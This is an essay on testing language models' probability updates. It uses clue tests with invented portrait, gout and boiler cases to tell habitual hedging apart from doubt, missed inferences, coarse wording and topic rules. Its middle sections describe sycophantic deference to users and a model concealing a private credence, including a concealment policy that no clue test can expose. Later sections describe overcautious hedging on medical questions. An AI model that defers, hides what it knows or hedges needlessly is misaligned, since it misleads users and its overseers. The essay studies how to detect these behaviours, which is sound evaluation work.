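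If large moves came mainly from uncertain models, measures of internal uncertainty should predict them well. Qi and Lerman tried two such measures on the open models. One was the gap between a model's stated confidence and how concentrated its probabilities were, and the other was the change in the entropy of those probabilities after the new statement. The gap predicted movement in Qwen and the change in entropy predicted it in Llama, but each explained only 3% or 4% of the variation.

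### Deferring to the user and to its own earlier answer

A model may weigh laboratory evidence sensibly but give in when the user states an opinion. Such sycophancy is hard to measure because an opinion can also be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence by comparing three prompts. The first gives a model some evidence and asks for the probability of an outcome. The second adds that a named person, such as Sam, believes the outcome will occur, and the third changes "Sam believes" to "I believe". Nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is better informed than Sam, so any extra change in the probability with the third prompt is probably sycophancy.

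The models forecast how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Attributing the belief to the user instead of a third party raised the log odds by 1.163 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 0.624 in the 3-billion version, 0.075 in GPT-4o mini and 0.069 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest of these shifts would move a probability of 0.5 to 0.76, and the smallest would move it to 0.52. The third party's opinion had a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, raising the log odds by 0.323. A tester who checked only for sycophancy towards the user would therefore miss most of GPT-4o mini's deference.

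Sycophancy can even make a model look like a better reasoner. Atwell and colleagues calculated the correct update from each model's own probabilities, much as Pal and colleagues did with the diabetes records. Adding the user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's average error by 0.097 where the model had already updated too far. The opinion lowered the error by 0.104 where the model had updated too little, because the social pressure happened to push it toward the correct answer. The overall change was close to zero. In a clue test, a model that underreacts to pigments could likewise reach 0.99 because the tester wrote "I think this settles it" under the laboratory report.

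Models can also favor their own earlier answers. In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although it gave the model no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. They didn't test whether a model is also less likely to revise a hedge it can see, but if it is, that is another reason to hide the first answer.

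### Recovering a hidden lean

Deferential models can be detected because they also respond to bad evidence. A model that conceals its knowledge may respond correctly to every clue, so that only its first answer is misleading. Clues that point in opposite directions can sometimes reveal the concealment, because the model's second answer in each case depends on what it actually believed at the start.

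Suppose a model privately gives a probability of 0.95 that the portrait dates from after 1900, perhaps because it recognises the sitter. It reports 0.5 when asked directly, but bases its answer on the 0.95 whenever the prompt contains any evidence about the date. In separate conversations, the tester shows it two clues, one favouring the later date by 19 to 1 and the other favouring the earlier date by the same ratio.

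The model's private odds are 19 to 1. The first clue alone multiplies them by 19, giving 361 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. The second clue alone divides them by 19, giving even odds, or 0.5. An honest model that started at 0.5 would end at 0.95 after the first clue and 0.05 after the second. Only the honest model's answers are equally far from 0.5.

We can recover the starting point from the two answers. If s is the log odds of the private credence and λ is the log likelihood ratio of each clue, then

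log odds after the clue for the later date = s + λ

log odds after the clue for the earlier date = s − λ

Adding these and dividing by two gives s. For the model with the hidden lean, the two log odds are 5.89 and 0, and half their sum is 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. For the honest model they are 2.94 and −2.94, and half their sum is zero.

Half the difference gives λ, so the tester also learns how much weight the model gave the clues. Many models update too little, but a model that makes only half the correct update from both clues still gives the right value of s, because the shortfalls cancel.

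The calculation fails when the model does not treat the two clues as equally strong. If the tester believes they are equal but the one for the later date is twice as strong, an honest model will seem to have started at 0.59. Gemma's oversensitivity to contradiction would cause an error in the other direction. Suppose the model at 0.95 gives twice the proper weight to the clue that contradicts it. Its log odds become 5.89 after the supporting clue and −2.94 after the contradicting one. Half their sum corresponds to a probability of 0.81, so the model seems to lean less than it does.

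A tester can check for unequal clues by using the same pair of clues on an invented portrait, which no model could know about. The recovered starting point should then be 0.5, unless the catalogue entry itself supports one answer over the other. If the invented portrait gives 0.59 and the real one gives 0.60, the clues are unequal and there is no sign of concealment.

Even a lopsided result doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. A report about the paint may prompt it to use information about the painter that it failed to use the first time. A placebo about the paint that gives no information about the date should help test for this. If the model starts favouring the later date after reading the placebo, it may only have needed a prompt. However, a model that hides its answer until any text about paint appears would do the same.

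### Why strong clues hide the lean

Very strong clues work best against default hedging, but they are poor at revealing a hidden lean because they push every model's answer close to 0 or 1, where the differences between the models' starting points almost disappear. The table gives the second answer after the clue for the later date, followed by the second answer after the clue for the earlier date.

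| Strength of each clue | Honest 0.5 | Private credence of 0.7 | Private credence of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.82 and 0.54 | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.98 and 0.11 | 0.997 and 0.50 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.996 and 0.02 | 0.999 and 0.16 |
| 9,999 to 1 | 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.99996 and 0.0002 | 0.99999 and 0.002 |

At 99 to 1, a private credence of 0.95 is easy to spot, because the model gives 0.16 when an honest one would give 0.01. A private credence of 0.7 is almost undetectable, and at 9,999 to 1 so is 0.95. The log odds differ by the same amount in every row, but models usually report whole percentages, and rounding obscures the difference. After 99-to-1 clues, a model with a private credence of 0.7 would round its answers to 1.00 and 0.02. If the tester counts the 1.00 as 0.99 to avoid infinite log odds, the private credence calculated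 from these answers is only 0.59.

With 2-to-1 clues, the same model gives 0.82 and 0.54, and the recovered value is 0.70. The model privately at 0.95 is even easier to spot, because it answers 0.90 after a clue that should have made it favour the earlier date. The tester should therefore use decisive clues to look for default hedging and partial clues to look for a hidden lean. Partial clues move an honest model only from 0.5 to 0.67 or 0.33, so the tester needs enough samples to distinguish that shift from noise.

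### Four policies under four kinds of clue

The next table compares the policies. Every model initially reports 0.5. The decisive clues have a strength of 99 to 1 and the partial clues 2 to 1. The unreliable clues are anonymous comments calling the portrait "obviously twentieth-century" or "obviously Victorian", which provide no evidence. Each cell gives the answer after clues for the later date, followed by the answer after clues for the earlier date. The policy of concealed knowledge has two rows, one for each version.

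| Policy | Decisive clues | Partial clues | Placebo | Unreliable clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest uncertainty | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Default hedging | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Deference | 0.99 and 0.01 | Near 0.99 and near 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Concealed knowledge (0.95), answering from the private credence once a clue appears | 0.999 and 0.16 | 0.97 and 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
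| Concealed knowledge (0.95), updating from the reported 0.5 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The unreliable clues also need to come in opposed pairs. After "obviously twentieth-century", the deferential model gives 0.99 and the first concealing model gives 0.95, which a tester could hardly tell apart. After "obviously Victorian", the deferential model drops to 0.01 while the concealing model stays at 0.95.

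Real models will rarely match a row exactly. Gemma, for example, responded to the adviser's accuracy like an honest updater but also gave weight to an adviser who was no better than chance. A more realistic approach is to measure how much of a model's movement after a good clue also appears after a worthless one.

A placebo can also change an answer in ways that none of these policies predicts. In an example from *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who was president of the United States and gave a firm but outdated answer, Joe Biden. When the prompt also told it to think about who had won the 2024 election, without naming the winner, it said it didn't know.

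### The policy that no clue can expose

The last row of the table is identical to the first because a model that assigns 0.95 internally, but always updates from its reported 0.5, gives the same answers as an honestly uncertain model. Half the sum of its log odds is zero. Changing the strength of the clues or adding more won't distinguish the two models, because the first responds to every clue as the uncertain one would.

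Tests of Bayesian consistency have the same limitation. Atwell and colleagues calculate the correct update from the probability a model first states, so this model would have no error. They say they treat stated probabilities as behavioural commitments, without assuming that they match anything inside the model.

A model can follow this policy without scheming. If it answers only from the text in the prompt and ignores what it learned in training, it will behave in exactly this way. Many developers ask for this when they build systems to answer questions from a company's documents. Before suspecting concealment, a tester should check whether the prompt contains such an instruction and tell the model that it may use everything it knows.

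If the model still reports 0.5, the evidence has to come from something other than clues. The neighbouring questions may help, unless the model hedges on those too. The model's internal activations may also help. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* cites earlier work that distinguishes models that lack an answer from models that encode the right one but fail to express it. In its own experiments, classifiers using averaged activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83 across three models and three sets of questions. Those classifiers needed labelled answers for training, and they judged answers that a model had given, which is easier than finding an answer that a hedging model hasn't stated.

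## Why a hedge may stay after a decisive clue

A model that still hedges after a decisive clue may be hedging by habit, but there are at least four other explanations. It may doubt the clue, fail to connect it with the question, describe its new view in words too vague to show the change, or follow a rule that requires caution on the topic. A tester can check for each of these. (Known chances and belief inertia can also leave an honest answer where it was.)

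Nobody seems to have published a clue test that uses a conclusive medical result, so this case is invented. A 58-year-old man has a hot, swollen knee, and the tester asks a model whether he has gout. The model answers that gout is possible and gives it a probability of 0.5. The tester then adds a lab report that fluid from the knee contains urate crystals, which doctors treat as conclusive evidence of gout. If the report favours gout by 99 to 1, the model should raise its probability to 0.99. Instead it repeats that gout is possible and adds that it can't rule out an infection.

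The remark about infection is medically sound, because a knee with gout can also be infected. Before looking for the cause of the hedge, the tester should check that the model is hedging about gout and not about something the report left open.

### Doubt about the report

The model may suspect that the tester made the report up. Suppose a genuine report is right 99 times in 100, while an invented one mentions urate crystals half the time, whether or not the patient has gout. If the model gives a probability of f to the report being invented, its answer should move from 0.5 to

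0.5 × f + 0.99 × (1 − f)

If the model gives a 10% probability that the report is invented, its answer should fall from 0.99 to 0.94. A 50% probability lowers the answer to about 0.75, and it takes a 90% probability to lower it to 0.55. The tester can therefore ask the model how likely the report is to be genuine. If the model gives a probability of 80%, its answer should have been 0.89, and doubt about the report can't explain why it stayed at 0.5.

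The tester can also tell the model to assume that the fluid came from this man's knee and that the laboratory identified the crystals correctly. If the answer then jumps to 0.99, doubt about the report was keeping it lower. That doubt isn't a fault in the model, especially when the tester did invent the report.

Models don't always accept a stipulation. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believed X. The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. When X was false, the models were right only 48.3% of the time, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. In their written reasoning, they often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. Telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy to 80.7%, while telling them to fact-check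 lowered it to 37.2%.

The results are only an analogy, since these models were confirming beliefs rather than updating probabilities. They suggest that a stipulation should explicitly tell the model not to question the report. Even with that instruction, about a fifth of the answers were wrong, so if a hedge stays after one stipulation, a tester can't rule out that the model still doubts the report.

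Stressing that a clue is certain may make a model more likely to keep its hedge. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when the speaker claimed to be up to 80% confident, but it dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points when the speaker claimed 100% confidence. A tester who calls the laboratory report "absolutely certain" might therefore lead the model to doubt it.

### A missed connection

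The model may accept the report as true but fail to infer what it means for this patient. The tester should ask it, in a separate conversation, to state the report's finding and explain what urate crystals in a swollen joint imply. If it can't answer correctly, the clue was not decisive for that model.

If the model has the relevant fact but still hedges about the man's knee, the tester can add that fact to the original prompt, for example by stating that such reports are 99 times as common for patients with gout as for other patients with a swollen knee. If the answer then moves to 0.99, the model had failed to use the fact in its first answer.

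Some results suggest that finding evidence and drawing conclusions from it are separate skills. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had models forecast events from the prediction market Kalshi, and a judge model graded their reasoning on a five-point scale. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence from their sources, but GPT-5 scored 4.14 for putting that evidence together and Gemini scored 3.19. Both models are old now, but the gap suggests that a model could answer the comprehension question correctly and still fail to draw the right conclusion from the clue.

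### Words too coarse to show the change

People use "possible" for a wide range of probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which it stood for anything from 17% to 89%. A decisive clue could therefore raise a model's probability of gout from 20% to 85%, and the model could reasonably say "gout is possible" both before and after.

The tester should ask the model for a probability as well as a written answer, both before and after giving the clue. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99 but the written answer keeps the same hedge, the model has updated and only its wording is at fault. This is still a problem for a patient who sees only the written answer, because they can't tell that the model is now nearly certain.

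Even when the hedging words change, readers may misjudge how much the model's confidence has changed. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to hedging words than people do, so a reader may underestimate a model's confidence.

When the tester has only the wording of the answers, as with old transcripts, another model can rank the hedging phrases by strength. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick gave consistently higher probabilities to stronger phrases, such as "almost certain", than to weaker ones, such as "unlikely". This method can reveal a change from "possible" to "very likely", but no grader can detect a change in confidence that the wording doesn't show.

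### A rule about the topic

A developer may have told the model not to diagnose patients, or the model may have learned in training to be cautious about medicine. The tester should first check the prompt for such an instruction, then change the topic but keep the logic the same.

To check whether the medical topic keeps the model hedging about the knee, a tester could ask a parallel question about a knocking boiler with two equally likely faults. The tester writes in the boiler prompt that a laboratory found a residue in the water, and that such reports are 99 times as common with the first fault as with the second. The tester also adds the corresponding sentence about urate crystals to the knee question, so that both prompts supply the same information. If the model then gives a probability of 0.99 for the first fault but 0.5 for the corresponding knee diagnosis, the medical topic is probably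 why it still hedges.

The severity of a scenario, as well as its subject, may affect whether a model hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier work by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. The tester could replace gout with a cancer, keep the stated rates the same, and see whether a model that answered firmly about gout starts to hedge.

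A safety caveat differs from a hedge because it can accompany a firm answer, as in "He has gout, and he should see a doctor about treatment." A tester who counted caveats as hedges would find hedging almost everywhere. In answers to harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, *Wrong with Confidence* found caveats 90.8% of the time when the user gave no identity and 94.4% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician. Claiming to be a doctor therefore seems unlikely to stop a model from being cautious.

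Whether such a rule makes the answer misleading depends on the model's wording. A user who reads "I can't give a diagnosis" learns that a rule is in force, but "It is unclear whether he has gout" is misleading, because it is clear from the report.

### Hedging by habit

To look for habit directly, the tester can measure how often the model hedges when it plainly knows the answer:

1. Collect easy questions with known answers.
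2. Ask each one several times, demanding a straight answer.
3. Keep the questions that the model always gets right.
4. Ask those again in new conversations, without the demand, and count the hedges.

The test should use questions with many possible answers, such as "Which substance forms the crystals in gout?" On yes-or-no questions, a model that always guesses "yes" would be right half the time, and repeating a question wouldn't expose the guess.

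Demanding a straight answer removes hedges. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) tested three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 50 factual and 50 subjective questions. Each question had a version that invited caveats, a plain version, and a version that demanded an answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in each reply from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

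| Type of question | Caveats invited | Plain question | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Subjective | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The experiment was small, with 900 responses and only one per combination of question, version and model. GPT-4o-mini graded all the answers, including its own, and a human rater gave exactly the same score in only 67 of 100 cases. The study didn't check whether the answers were correct.

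The plain factual questions come closest to measuring habitual hedging, and the models hardly hedged on them. When invited to add caveats, though, the models sometimes hedged even on questions like who wrote *Hamlet*. A tester should therefore word the question the same way before and after the clue, without inviting the model to be nuanced.

A firm answer under pressure doesn't prove that the model knew something. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was pressed for a straight answer on whether eating meat is ethical, it said no, then called its own answer misleading. Similarly, if the tester demanded a straight answer about the man's knee before showing the report, the model might say "gout" only because it was told to give an answer. The check for habit therefore uses only questions with known answers.

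### How much a hedge reveals

If models often hedged by habit, their hedges would carry little information about whether their answers were right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedges separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by about 2.2. A hedge was therefore roughly as informative as the supplier's stamp on the portrait's canvas.

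The 11.1% is a rough upper limit on habitual hedging among the right answers, since some of the hedged ones were presumably lucky guesses that deserved a hedge. Too little hedging was the more common failure, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The study tested five open-weight models with instructions to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. Its raters also didn't count words like "likely" and "generally" as hedges, so the study would have missed milder habitual hedging.

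*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that expressed confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what a model knows. If so, further training should be able to change that style. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using a method they call faithful uncertainty tuning.

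Researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions. They measured the model's confidence in each answer as the share of the other answers that didn't contradict it. They then added a matching phrase, such as "possible" for a confidence between 0.4 and 0.55 or "certain" for one above 0.9, and trained the model on the reworded answers, without needing to know which answers were right.

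They scored how well the models' wording matched their confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this to between 0.55 and 0.59, and the training raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the phrase was part of the sentence. In the largest model, this version of the training lowered the share of right answers by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

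*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also found that training can make hedging words useful. On one set of factual questions, its trained model's wording predicted correctness better than the confidence figures that models stated. Hedging words can therefore be quite informative, even if models don't use them well by default.

Eikema and colleagues didn't test how their models respond to new evidence. After the report on the knee, a trained model's sampled answers should mostly agree on gout, so its wording should become firmer. But the method can't fix a model whose only answer is "it could be either". Those answers never contradict each other, so the method would treat the model as fully confident in them. The method also doesn't prevent confident mistakes, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

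### Forecasts that stay near the middle

The clearest claims of habitual hedging come from forecasting, though they mostly concern older models. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIA Forecaster* that language models pull their forecasts towards 0.5, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 might get 0.6. They suspected that training on human preferences was the cause, but did not test this.

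In one example using a past question, OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month after the information cutoff of 21 July 2024. The model lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against unlikely events. This is weak evidence that the model hedges out of habit, because the Paris Olympics took place during that month and were a good reason to be careful.

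Better evidence is that moving the forecasts away from 0.5 improved them. The correction multiplies their log odds by a constant greater than 1. A constant of about 4.3, for example, turns 0.6 into 0.85. The log odds of 0.5 are zero, so the correction can't help a model that always says 0.5. It works only if the forecasts are already on the correct side of 0.5. The models' forecasts therefore reflected relevant information but understated it, which is a milder fault than ignoring it.

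Newer systems may not have this fault. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts, and the Brier score got 1.68% worse. The comparison is indirect because the questions were different, but it is a reason to treat the 2025 finding as applying only to older models until someone repeats it on current ones.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* comes closer to a clue test because its prompts included the market's odds. A market price near certainty is a very strong clue, yet Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an equally extreme forecast. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. This comparison used a sample of 100 events and only outcomes that came true, so it can't show whether caution helped when the market was wrong. Llama 4 Scout also had the lowest score of the five models for putting evidence together, at 2.29 out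 of 5. Its hedging may therefore have come from a failure to connect the evidence rather than from habit.

### Which non-updates count against a model

The table shows how the follow-ups would distinguish five models that all answered "gout is possible" after the report. It assumes that each model has only one problem, and that the model that doubts this report also doubts the one on the boiler.

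| Why the hedge stayed | Number after the report | Report stipulated as true | Meaning of the crystals stated | Boiler question | Hedges on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Few |
| Missed connection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Few |
| Coarse wording | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Few |
| Topic rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | On medical questions |
| Habit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Many, on any topic |

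A hedge that stays after a decisive clue is stronger evidence of habit when the tester has ruled out more of the other explanations. Suppose habit causes one in ten of the hedges a tester examines. Suppose also that habitual hedges stay in 95 trials out of 100, while other hedges stay in 30 out of 100, for one of the other four reasons. Seeing a hedge stay then multiplies the odds of habit by about 3.2, which raises its probability from 0.10 to only 0.26.

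If the follow-ups explain 25 of those 30 innocent cases, a non-update they leave unexplained multiplies the original odds of habit by 19, raising its probability to 0.68. If the model also hedges on many easy questions, a pattern we can suppose is ten times as common among habitual hedgers, the probability rises to about 0.95. These figures are invented, but a single unchanged answer can make habit the most likely explanation only if habit is fairly common or the follow-ups are very thorough.

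If a model repeats the same hedged wording after a decisive clue and gives no probability, that is almost no evidence that it hedges out of habit. A move from 0.5 to 0.8 is also weak evidence of habit, because many models update too little and a habitual hedger wouldn't have moved at all. The evidence is much stronger if the model stays at 0.5 after each of two opposed clues, despite having correctly explained what each one implies and accepted it as genuine. If the same model answers the boiler question firmly, the tester should distrust its hedges about medicine but has no reason yet to distrust its hedges about anything else.
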